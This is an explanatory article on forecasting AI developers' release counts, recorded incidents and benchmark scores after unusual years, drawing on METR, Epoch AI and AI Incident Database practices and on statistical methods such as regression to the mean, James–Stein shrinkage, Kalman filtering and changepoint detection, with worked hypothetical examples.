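# Updating forecasts of AI developers' releases, incidents and benchmark scores after unusual years

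## What is being forecast, and what can make a year unusual?

Some AI forecasts concern individual developers, the companies and laboratories that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A forecaster may want to know how many models a developer will publish next year, how often its systems will appear in records of harm, or how well its best model will do on standard tests. The forecaster would naturally start from the developer's own past, but this is harder after a year that doesn't resemble that past.

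Suppose a developer released about six models a year from 2022 to 2025 and then twelve in 2026. Its best model's score on a broad index of ability rose ten points a year to reach 130 in 2025, then jumped to 146 in 2026. A public database of AI accidents used to gain about ten entries a year involving its systems, but gained only one in 2026. A forecast of six, twelve or eighteen releases for 2027 is defensible, depending on why 2026 turned out as it did. Before choosing, the forecaster has to know what each of these figures measures.

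### Releases per year

A release is a model that a developer makes publicly available, but the number of releases depends on the counting rule, because developers publish models in families and revise them under new version numbers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, keeps a dated log of the models it has tested in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Between August 2025 and April 2026 it added six OpenAI models: GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The count falls to four without the two Codex models, which OpenAI specialised for programming, and to one if only new whole-number generations of the main GPT line are included. A release count therefore needs a stated rule that stays the same from year to year.

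The log is also a poor substitute for a release calendar. Its dates show when METR added each result, sometimes well after the model came out, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record. As of May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no measurement. Release counts taken from a tester's list therefore depend partly on how much testing the tester has done.

### Recorded incidents per year

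An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The number of harmful events depends partly on exposure, meaning the amount of use in which they could occur (users, queries, miles driven). The number recorded in a given database also depends on the reporting probability, the chance that an event is recorded there.

The AI Incident Database is the main public collection of AI incidents. Its founders modelled it partly on the registers of software flaws kept by computer-security specialists, and its aim is to make incidents less likely to recur. By the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database's human editors had catalogued over 750 incidents, backed by more than 3,000 third-party reports.

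*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' current rules. Editors check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped produce the harm, harm or a credible near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source that supports the essentials. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power counts as a near miss, but one that detects its own odd movement and shuts itself down usually doesn't, because its built-in safeguard worked. Editors put papers describing theoretical attacks in a separate category, "issues", and normally leave out chatbot outages altogether.

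Each event gets one record, however many articles, lawsuits or regulators' letters follow. Editors date the record by when the harm happened, if they can establish that, and not by when they entered it. An entry made in 2026 can therefore raise the count for 2021. For example, the batch that editors added between May and July 2026 includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. "Incidents in 2026" can mean events of that year or records created in that year, and the two totals will differ. Our World in Data, which charts the yearly totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), warns that the counts for past years keep changing.

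Incident counts for a single developer also depend on whether that developer was identified. Each record has one field for whoever built the AI system and another for whoever used it, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the builder from a system's style or market share. A scam video made with an unidentified tool therefore adds to the yearly total but not to any named company's. Counts vary by database too. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, is built from news articles and lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many records as the AI Incident Database.

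### Benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is, in the simplest case, the share it completes. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until scores saturate. Scores can saturate below 100% because some benchmarks contain faulty questions that no good model should be expected to get "right".

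This makes each benchmark useful for only a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and a superb one both score 100%. A benchmark can only distinguish models in the middle. To address this, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) to put models of very different ability on one scale.

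AI models that have been scored on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. If the same models do well on benchmark A and badly on benchmark B, then B is harder, and a model scored only on B can still be placed relative to one scored only on A. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that uses the table of scores to jointly estimate each AI model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Steepness varies a lot. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

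Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and reports every other model's score with a 90% interval. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Because Epoch AI estimates everything at once, new test results can slightly change the scores of old models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a comparison with IQ to caution that a ten-point step need not mean the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

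METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), instead expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that range from seconds of work (identifying which file probably holds a password) to many hours (repairing a neural network with scrambled input tables). They pay skilled people to do the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. Where no usable human time exists, they estimate it. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR reads an 80% horizon off the same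 curve, and it is always shorter.

This number doesn't measure how long an AI system works on its own, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

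The number is also not very precise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. The task set has few long tasks, and METR later marked anything above 16 hours on it as unreliable. METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

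### Four explanations of an unusual year

A year can be unusual by chance, because of things that could have gone the other way without anything about the developer being different. A launch might slip from December to January, a bystander might happen to film an accident, or a test might happen to suit the model. For instance, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours on all of METR's tasks but about 7 hours on the private ones alone, and the gap came almost entirely from a handful of public tasks. If chance explains the whole surprise, next year should return to the old record or trend. It should not overshoot in the other direction, because a lucky year doesn't make an unlucky one more likely.

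A change in counting or measurement can make a year look unusual even when the developer has not changed. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and moved to new testing software, GPT-5's time horizon went from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model was the same. Incident counts can shift in the same way. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that a cluster of entries from Kosovo exists partly because he deliberately went back through local coverage there. A one-off search like that inflates a single batch, and the count can drop again in the next. A permanent new rule keeps the figure at its new level, so the forecaster has to recount the earlier years before calling any year unusual.

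A level shift is a one-time jump that lasts, after which growth continues at the old rate. Suppose a developer starts to publish a separate programming version of every model. Its yearly count of releases would double once and stay doubled. The forecast for next year would then start from the new level and add the usual growth.

In a slope change, the growth rate changes and stays changed. The widely discussed candidate in late 2026 was Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. After a slope change, next year's forecast has to include the new pace as well as the new level, and the forecast error from misjudging the slope grows with each further year.

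For the hypothetical developer at the start, each explanation taken alone gives a different 2027 (all numbers invented):

| Cause of the odd 2026 | Releases in 2027 | Index score in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6 | 150 |
| New counting or testing rule that stays | 12, with earlier years also higher after a recount | 156, with earlier models also higher |
| Level shift | 12 | 156 |
| Slope change | 18 | 162 |

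In the score column, the forecast of 150 is above the 146 already reached even if 2026 was pure luck, because the old trend kept rising. A year later, observers would see a gain of only four points and might well announce a slowdown, even though the developer had kept improving at the same rate as before.

The same explanations apply to the quiet incident year. If the low count was due to chance, the next year's count should return to about ten entries. If the level shifted, say because the developer withdrew a troublesome product, the next year's count should again be near one. A downward trend, however, could barely continue, since a count can't fall below zero.

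Real years usually combine a bit of luck with a real change, so a sensible forecast often lies between the rows of the table. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for moving an estimate part of the way from an observed result towards an expected value. Twelve releases in 2026 fit both a level shift and a slope change, so a forecaster cannot tell which occurred from that year alone.

### One developer or the field, one number or a range

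Forecasting the whole field differs from forecasting one developer, even with the same index. A developer's next model can easily score below its last, but the field's best score to date can't fall unless someone revises the measurements. One company's bad year has less effect on field totals, while a change in how editors work can shift every company's incident count at once. Comparing a developer with the field is therefore useful, because if all developers' counts doubled together, the cause probably lies outside any one of them.

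Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a field forecast, a prediction market in which traders bet on the top score that Epoch AI will report at the end of the year, whichever developer achieves it. Under the market's rules, if Epoch AI revises its method, the latest official scores count, and the person settling the bet may adjust them to keep them comparable.

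In one snapshot of the market, traders gave 28% to a score between 170 and 175, 26% to the band just above it, and 8% to 185 or more. A point forecast would reduce this to one number, which is handy for planning but leaves out the uncertainty that a range keeps. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Its median is 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend alone pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, so the median already includes the writer's judgement that growth might recently have sped up.

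Combining explanations into one number can also mislead. Someone who thinks the hypothetical developer's twelve releases were equally likely to be luck or a level shift gets an average of nine for 2027, which neither explanation predicts. A forecast of "about six or about twelve, with even odds" would be more informative, and more useful to a reader who has to plan for one or the other.

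## Why are extreme results followed by more ordinary ones, and how large is the correction?

The standard method for dividing a surprise between luck and real change grew out of research on heredity. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. The average height in his population was 68¼ inches. Tall couples had tall children, but on average the children were only two-thirds as far above 68¼ inches as their parents, so a couple 3 inches above average would have children averaging about 2 inches above it. Short couples' children were likewise closer to the average than their parents.

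Galton explained regression by ancestry. A child inherits partly from its parents and partly from remoter ancestors, who as a group are about average, and he compared the result to wine diluted with a fixed proportion of water. But he found that regression also works backwards in time, so it doesn't imply that people become more alike with each generation. When he started from the sons, their parents were less extreme, deviating from the average only a third as much. The fraction is smaller in this direction because the average of two parents' heights varies less than one person's height. Couples of about average height vastly outnumber very tall couples, so a very tall man is more often the unusually tall son of fairly ordinary parents than the typical son of very tall ones.

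When an extreme result is partly due to chance, the next one tends to be less extreme. This tendency, called regression to the mean, requires only that good cases be more common than superb ones, with no force pushing results back to normal. For example, a record benchmark score is more likely to come from a good developer with some luck than from a superb developer with none.

### The formula

The usual model treats an observed result as a true level plus noise. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* uses the definition from classical test theory, the framework psychologists use for exam scores, in which the true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions under identical conditions. Noise is the difference between a single result and that average. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score.

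Let x be the observed result and m the result that the forecaster expected beforehand, for instance the average for comparable cases. A reasonable estimate of the true level lies somewhere between them, at m + w(x − m), where w is the fraction of the surprise to keep. To find the best w, write T for the variance of true levels around m (the square of their typical spread) and E for the variance of the noise. The error of the estimate is then

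w × noise − (1 − w) × (true level − m).

The noise and the true level are unrelated, so the average squared error is w²E + (1 − w)²T. The first term is the price of believing noise, and the second is the price of ignoring real differences. Their sum is smallest when w = T / (T + E), which is the reliability, r: the share of the variation in observed results that comes from real differences. So

estimate = m + r(x − m), with r = T / (T + E).

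Putting this value back into the error gives a remaining variance of rE.

Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, use the same rule for exam scores and credit it to Kelley (1947). Wainer (2000) points out that when a test is completely unreliable, the best estimate is the group average, whatever the person scored, and that no correction is needed when the test is perfectly reliable.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's new model was expected to score 150 on an index but scored 160. True levels typically differ from expectations by 4 points, and measurement noise is typically 3 points, so reliability is 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64. The estimate of the model's true level is therefore 150 + 0.64 × 10 = 156.4, which attributes 6.4 points of the surprise to ability and 3.6 to luck. The remaining uncertainty is the square root of 0.64 × 9, or 2.4 points.

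The size of the correction depends heavily on the noise. All these figures are hypothetical, with the same expected score, true spread and result as before:

| Typical noise (points) | Reliability | Estimated true level | Remaining uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 159.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 156.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 155.0 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 152.0 | 3.6 |

A forecast of the next observed score needs a wider range than an estimate of the true level, because the next measurement will have its own noise. If the model in the 3-point row took an equally noisy new test, the forecast would still centre on 156.4, but its typical error would be √(5.76 + 9), or about 3.8 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the second score has about an 83% chance of falling below 160, even though the model has not changed.

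The same arithmetic applies to the invented developer in the previous section, whose score of 146 was 6 points above its trend. With a reliability of 0.64, about 3.8 of those points are real. If they last and the old growth of ten points a year continues, the forecast for 2027 is about 154. It would be 150 if all 6 points were luck and 156 if they were all a lasting shift in level.

### The baseball test

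A forecaster rarely knows m or r, but can estimate both from the records of a group of comparable cases, an approach called empirical Bayes. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) tested this on the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts, or at-bats, that produce a hit. Each player had exactly 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season, and the paper used these to predict his average for the rest of the season, which could then be checked against the actual result.

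They included one unusually good hitter, Roberto Clemente, to make the test harder. The other 17 were all the players whom the New York Times listed with 45 at-bats in either of two weekly reports. The 18 players had averaged .265, meaning a hit in 26.5% of at-bats, and ranged from .156 for the weakest to .400 for Clemente.

Some of that spread had to be luck, because 45 attempts is not many. Efron and Morris first rescaled the averages so that luck alone would give each a variance of 1. If all 18 players were equally skilled, their squared distances from the group mean would then add up to about 17. The actual total was about 19. They estimated the share of the spread due to luck by dividing 15 (the number of players minus three, an adjustment for estimating the mean from the same data) by the actual total, which gave 0.791. That left a reliability of 0.209, so they kept about a fifth of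 each player's distance from the average. Clemente's .400 became .290, and Thurman Munson's .178 became .244.

The raw averages predicted the rest of the season with a total squared error of 17.56 on the rescaled measure, compared with 5.01 for the shrunken averages. Shrinkage gave the better estimate for 15 of the 18 players. The statistician John Tukey had told a meeting in 1972 that such methods would reduce error by no more than 10% in practical problems.

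Eighteen players in one spring is a small test. Brown (2008), in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, ran a larger one, using the first three months of the 2005 season to predict the rest. He had 567 batters with at least 11 at-bats in the first half, and could check his predictions for 499 of them. With the error of the raw averages set at 1, predicting the overall average for every batter gave an error of 0.852, and a shrinkage formula like that of Efron and Morris gave 0.525. Individual records therefore improved on the overall average as a forecast, but only when they were shrunk toward it.

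### Why shrinkage works even for unrelated cases

The mathematics behind the baseball result comes from Stein (1956), *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*. Stein proved that for three or more unknown quantities, some other method has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each quantity by its own observed value. James and Stein published an explicit formula in 1961. It assumes that noise follows a bell curve of known width, but the true values can be anything, even completely unrelated to each other. If the formula shrinks results towards their own average, as in baseball, it needs at least four quantities.

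Moving a set of noisy results towards a fixed point reduces their expected total squared error if the move is small enough. Suppose a forecaster has N results, each with noise of variance 1, and moves them all a small fraction c of the way towards the point. The noise then contributes (1 − c)²N to the error instead of N, a reduction of roughly 2cN. The move also shrinks real differences, which adds c² times the sum of the squared true distances from the point. When c is small enough, this addition is smaller than the reduction because c² is tiny compared with c.

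How large this small correction should be depends on the true distances, which are unknown. The forecaster can estimate their size from the observed results, whose squared distances from the point add up, on average, to the sum of the true squared distances plus N. The guarantee holds only with at least three results, because one or two give too rough an estimate.

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes how the result seemed paradoxical, because Clemente's hits raise the prediction for Munson even though they had no effect on Munson's batting. They raise it mainly by raising the group average, which is evidence about what major-league players can do.

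A forecaster with few comparable cases gains much less from the correction, because m and r are themselves uncertain. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, another textbook chapter, gives a formula for the expected error. For 20 cases whose true differences are as large as the noise, with noise variance 1, the raw results have an expected total squared error of 20. A forecaster who knew m and r would reduce this to 10, and one who estimated them from the data would reduce it to 11.5. With only six cases, the corresponding errors are 6, 3 and 4.5, so having to estimate m and r removes half of the possible gain. Someone comparing the leading AI developers is closer to the six-case example.

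### Estimating reliability

Whether a baseball player gets a hit is roughly like a weighted coin toss, so we can calculate how much luck to expect in 45 attempts. A forecaster who knows the variance of the noise can subtract it from the variance of the results to get the variance of the true differences, then divide that by the variance of the results to get r. If the results in a hypothetical group have a variance of 25 and the noise has a variance of 9, the true differences have a variance of 16 and r is 16/25. In small groups, the subtraction can give a negative number. Brown's version of the method then sets the true variance to zero and so predicts the group average for everyone.

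We can estimate the noise in index scores from published error ranges. If the errors follow a bell curve, dividing half the width of an ECI score's 90% interval by roughly 1.64 gives the standard deviation of the noise. An interval from 155 to 165 would imply a standard deviation of about 3 points. This estimate includes only the uncertainty that Epoch AI's method captures, so it's probably best to treat it as a minimum.

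If nobody has estimated the noise, the forecaster can estimate r by measuring the same cases twice. The two sets of results share their true levels but not their noise, so their covariance (how much they vary together) is T, while each set has variance T + E. The correlation between them is therefore T / (T + E), which is r.

If there is no second full measurement, a forecaster can split one long test in half. *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* describes the procedure for psychological tasks, which is to score each person on both halves and correlate the scores. This correlation understates the full test's reliability because half a test is noisier than a whole one. The standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, converts a half-test correlation h into 2h / (1 + h). In the hypothetical example with true variance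 16 and noise variance 9, each half has noise variance 18, so the halves correlate at 16/34, or 0.47. The formula converts this to 0.64, the reliability of the full test.

The result of any single split could be a fluke, so *The Reliability of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in Clinical Practice* makes 100,000 random splits of a neurological test and examines the whole distribution of results. The same could be done with the tasks in an AI benchmark, but splitting can only detect noise that differs between the halves. If the whole benchmark happens to suit one model's training, the model will score too high on both halves, and the luck will be mistaken for ability.

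A reliability figure calculated across all models can also be too high for judging a surprise, because T in the formula is the variance of true levels around the forecast. Suppose the true levels of models on some index have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Reliability across all those models is 400/409, or 0.98, which would make a ten-point surprise look almost entirely real. But if true levels have a standard deviation of only 4 points around the trend, the r that applies to the surprise is 16/25, or 0.64. The same index can be very good at separating weak models from excellent ones and only mediocre at showing whether a slightly higher score reflects real improvement or luck.

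### Why the top of the list is the most overrated

In the 1970 baseball data, all eight players who started above the group average did worse over the rest of the season, and nine of the ten who started below it did better. Wainer notes that people often mistake regression effects for something substantive. Here they could easily invent explanations, such as complacency among the early leaders and tougher coaching for the others.

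An observed average contains both the true average and some error, so the largest in a collection tends to be an overestimate and the smallest an underestimate (Goldberg and Kercheval, 2023, *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector*). The highest result usually reflects both a high true level and good luck.

The effect can be large even when there is nothing to find. Suppose ten hypothetical developers all have a true level of exactly 150, and noise is 3 points. The best observed score among them will average about 154.6, and the "leader" will be whoever was luckiest. If the ten really do differ, with the same 4-point spread as before, the top score averages about 157.7, while the true level of the developer that achieved it averages only about 154.9. So a forecaster who takes the leader's score at face value will overrate it by nearly 3 points on average, without any mistake in the measurement.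 (Developers who publish the best of many test runs add a further bias of their own.)

Shrinkage corrects this, but it bunches the estimates too tightly as a group, even though each is the best available for its own developer. In the example, observed scores have a spread of 5 points and true levels a spread of 4, but the shrunken estimates have a spread of only 3.2. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* calls this overshrinking. Because the gaps between shrunken estimates tend to be too small, a forecast of how far the best developer will be ahead of the rest should also use the remaining uncertainty around each estimate.

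### Where the correction goes wrong

Under the theorem, shrinkage lowers total error, but it can make an individual estimate worse. Clemente's shrunken average was .290, and he went on to hit .346. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* repeats the exercise with 1,000 simulated seasons of 90 at-bats per player, and the shrunken estimate for Clemente was below his true level in every one. The chapter notes that baseball fans knew he had led the league over the previous several years and didn't belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters.

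One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move any result. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* sets the limit at one typical unit of noise, .066 in this case, which would put Clemente at .334. This reduces the overall improvement by only about 10%. In the hypothetical index example, the same limit would make almost no difference, stopping the estimate at 157 instead of 156.4. The limit matters most when reliability is low and a result is far from the group.

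Large groups allow a better correction, because the data can show that a few members are exceptional. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, gives an example with 6,033 genes, each scored for how differently it behaves in prostate cancer patients and healthy people. The noise has a spread of 1. Most genes show little or no difference, but a few probably show a large one. The James–Stein formula reduces a score of 4 to 0.901, while a method that doesn't assume the true differences follow a bell curve reduces it only to 2.555. But Efron says there would be little hope of seeing such detail with 20 cases or fewer, and there aren't thousands of AI developers. Forecasters therefore need outside knowledge to identify exceptional developers, as a baseball fan could have done from memory with Clemente.

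Choosing the comparison group is a harder problem, because it can change even the direction of the correction. Pitchers are baseball's specialist throwers, and most of them bat badly. In the first half of 2005, pitchers in Brown's data averaged .153, other players .255, and everyone together .240. If a hypothetical pitcher hit .200, shrinking towards the average for all players would raise his estimate, while shrinking towards the average for pitchers would lower it. Brown found that treating pitchers and other players separately worked much better. Predicting each group's average for all its members cut the error to 0.378 of the error from using raw averages for non-pitchers, and to 0.127 for pitchers. More elaborate formulas barely improved on that, and James–Stein did slightly worse for pitchers.

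The comparison group for an AI developer might be its closest rivals, every company that trains models, or its own past results. Suppose a model scores 160 with noise of 3 points. Against close rivals, with an average of 150 and a true spread of 4, reliability is 0.64 and the estimate is 156.4. Against a broad field, with an average of 135 and a true spread of 12, reliability is 0.94 and the estimate is 158.5. The broad field has a much lower average but lowers the estimate less, because its wide spread makes a score of 160 less surprising. The closer group is probably the better choice if it resembles the developer in ways that affect the score, such as budget and computing power, and if the forecaster picked it before seeing the result.

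It is easy to let the data influence the point towards which a forecast is shrunk. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) explains that someone who does this without reliable knowledge of the true value loses the usual guarantee, and is likely to have a larger error than with no shrinkage at all. A forecaster makes a similar mistake by seeing a spectacular score and then deciding that the company should be compared with other spectacular companies.

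Scores can also be shrunk towards a trend line instead of a flat average. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes 157 healthy volunteers whose kidney function declined with age. To predict the result for a new person of 55, a statistician could use the score of the only 55-year-old in the data, −0.01, or the value on the line fitted to everyone, −1.46. Most statisticians would prefer the line, according to the chapter. The chapter's method then shrinks each person's score towards the line at that person's age. AI scores that rise every year should be treated the same way, with release date in place of age. Otherwise the formula would pull each new model's score back towards the average of older models.

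Finally, the formula assumes that the true level does not change between the result and the forecast. Galton studied height partly because it hardly changes during 35 years of adult life. Brown tested the assumption for batting and found that players' monthly results were consistent with constant ability through the season, although some players looked streaky over ten-day stretches. But an AI developer can hire a new team, buy ten times the computing power or change its training method in a few months. Its true level in 2026 may then be a poor guide to 2027 even if the forecaster has estimated it perfectly, and a run of surprises in the same direction may mean that m is out of date.

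## How can a forecaster tell a lucky year from a lasting change?

A developer's true level probably drifts a little every year, and occasionally it jumps or starts to climb faster. Statisticians have a simple rule for gradual drift and a slightly longer calculation for sudden changes.

### A level that drifts

The rule for drift is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Meinhold and Singpurwalla explain it in *Understanding the Kalman Filter* with the example of tracking a satellite. Nobody can observe the satellite's position and speed directly. Tracking stations measure distances and angles with some error, and the physics of orbits gives a rough prediction of where the satellite will be next. The tracker compares that prediction with the new measurement and moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference.

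To do the same for a developer, take its yearly score relative to the expected trend, so that ordinary growth drops out. Suppose that the true level moves each year by a random amount with variance Q, and that each observed score is the true level plus noise with variance R. Let P be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the level just before a new score arrives. The score will miss the forecast partly because the forecaster had the level wrong, which contributes P, and partly because of noise, which contributes R. The best fraction of the miss to keep is therefore

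K = P / (P + R).

This is the reliability formula for a fixed level, with the forecaster's current uncertainty replacing the spread of true levels. K is called the Kalman gain.

The new score reduces the uncertainty from P to P(1 − K). The level then drifts for another year, which adds Q. After a few years the reduction and the addition balance, so P stops changing and PK = Q. Substituting the formula for K gives P² = Q(P + R), and the positive solution is

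P = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2.

If drift and noise have equal variance (Q = R), then P is 1.62R and K settles at 1.62/2.62, or 0.62. If the drift variance is a quarter of the noise variance, P is 0.64R and K settles at 0.39. Meinhold and Singpurwalla work through a case in between, with noise variance 2 and drift variance 1, where K is exactly 0.5. With no drift, K keeps falling towards zero, because each new score makes up a smaller share of a growing average.

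The table shows what these values mean for a hypothetical developer whose true level jumps by 10 points and stays there, with no noise in the later scores.

| Q / R | K | Points absorbed after 1 score | After 2 scores | After 3 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 9.9 |

The forecaster still has to estimate Q and R, and one way is to compare each of a developer's yearly changes with the next. If noise inflates one year's score, the change into that year is too large and the change out of it is too small by the same amount. Neighbouring changes therefore have a covariance of −R, while each change has a variance of Q + 2R. For example, if a hypothetical developer's changes have a variance of 27 and a neighbouring covariance of −9, then Q and R are both 9 and K is 0.62. But a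 developer with five yearly scores has only four changes, far too few for a usable estimate. It's probably better to pool several developers, or to take R from a published error range and estimate only Q.

### Exponential smoothing is the same rule

Many forecasters use this rule without the theory. Simple exponential smoothing, a standard method for things like sales figures, keeps a running estimate of the level and corrects it after each result. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, writes it as

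new level = old level + α × error,

where the error is the result minus the forecast. With α set to the settled value of K, this is the Kalman filter for a drifting level, and Meinhold and Singpurwalla show the equivalence algebraically.

The name comes from the rule's weights on past results. The latest result has a weight of K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on. With K at 0.62, the last three results make up 62%, 24% and 9% of the estimate. With K at 0.39, they make up 39%, 24% and 15%, so older results matter more.

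Scores that grow every year need a second equation for the yearly growth. In Holt's method, which the same chapter covers, each forecast error is multiplied by α to adjust the level and by β to adjust the yearly growth. For the invented developer that reached 146 in 2026, 6 points above its trend, the forecast for 2027 is 150 + 6α + 6β. This equals the earlier forecast for chance when α and β are both 0, for a level shift when α is 1 and β is 0, and for a slope change when both are 1. With α at 0.62 and β at 0.1, the forecast is 154.3.

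With smoothing, the forecaster therefore makes the same compromise between luck and lasting change every year. This works well when movements are small and frequent. It works badly when a developer has long ordinary stretches and an occasional big change, because the forecast moves too far after every fluke and not far enough after a lasting jump.

### Weighing rival explanations

In *A Bayesian Approach to Short-term Forecasting* (1971), Harrison and Stevens proposed a system that allows for changes in level, changes in slope and one-off disturbances, and recalculates the probability of each with every new result.

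In a hypothetical case, a developer's score lands 8 points above its trend. Based on how often such surprises have lasted in the past, the forecaster puts the probability of chance at 40%, a level shift at 40%, and a slope change at 20%. If it was chance, the next score should be on the old trend. After a level shift it should be 8 points above the old trend, and after a slope change 16 points above, because the extra growth will have happened twice. Noise typically moves a score 4 points from its true level.

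The next score is 9 points above the old trend. If noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the relative likelihood of a miss is exp(−miss² / (2 × 4²)). Each new weight is the likelihood times the earlier weight, divided by the sum of the three products (0.463).

| Explanation | Weight before | Predicted score | Miss | Likelihood | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
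| Chance | 0.40 | 0 | 9 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 7% |
| Level shift | 0.40 | 8 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.388 | 84% |
| Slope change | 0.20 | 16 | 7 | 0.216 | 0.043 | 9% |

The second score is about twelve times as likely after a level shift as after a fluke, which is enough to outweigh fairly sceptical starting weights. A forecaster who began with 70% on chance, 20% on a level shift and 10% on a slope change would now hold about 21%, 71% and 8%.

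A third score would separate the level shift from the slope change much more sharply, because their predictions have moved apart. It should be 0 points above the old trend if the earlier scores were luck, 8 if the level shifted and 24 if the slope changed. A score of 7 would raise the probability of a level shift to 98% and practically rule out a slope change. A score of 23 would raise the probability of a slope change from 9% to 99%. A score of 1 would be less decisive, raising the probability of luck from 7% to only 27%, because the previous score of 9 is still hard to explain as a second piece of luck. The average forecast for the third score is about 9 points above the old trend, which doesn't show the 9% chance of a score near 24.

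This version is too confident because it assumes that the shift, if there was one, was exactly 8 points. A shift of 5 points with 3 points of luck would have looked the same. If the first score is the forecaster's only evidence about the size of the change, the predictions are still 8 and 16, but their typical errors are 5.7 and 8.9 points instead of 4. The weights after the score of 9 then become about 8%, 74% and 18%. The level shift is still the most likely explanation, but the slope change is twice as likely as in the simple calculation.

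A forecaster can't tell from later scores alone whether a jump is a level shift or the result of a permanent change in how the benchmark is run, since both cause a lasting jump. Telling them apart requires running the old models on the new version of the benchmark.

### When the date of the change is unknown

In the example, the forecaster knew when any change would have happened. In a longer record, it could have happened in any year. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) handles this by assigning a probability to each possible "run length", the time since the last change. The method makes a forecast for each run length using only the data since that change, then averages the forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of the run lengths.

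When a new result arrives, every run either grows by one step or ends and restarts at zero. The hazard rate is the assumed chance that a change ends the run at each step. Run lengths that predicted the new result well become more probable relative to those that predicted it badly.

When data are scarce, the hazard rate strongly affects the estimated probability of a lasting change. Suppose a forecaster expects such a change about once in ten years, so the hazard rate is 0.1, and this year's result is five times as likely under a new regime as under the old one. The odds of a change are then 0.1 × 5 to 0.9, so its probability is only 36%. A result thirty times as likely under the new regime would raise it to 77%.

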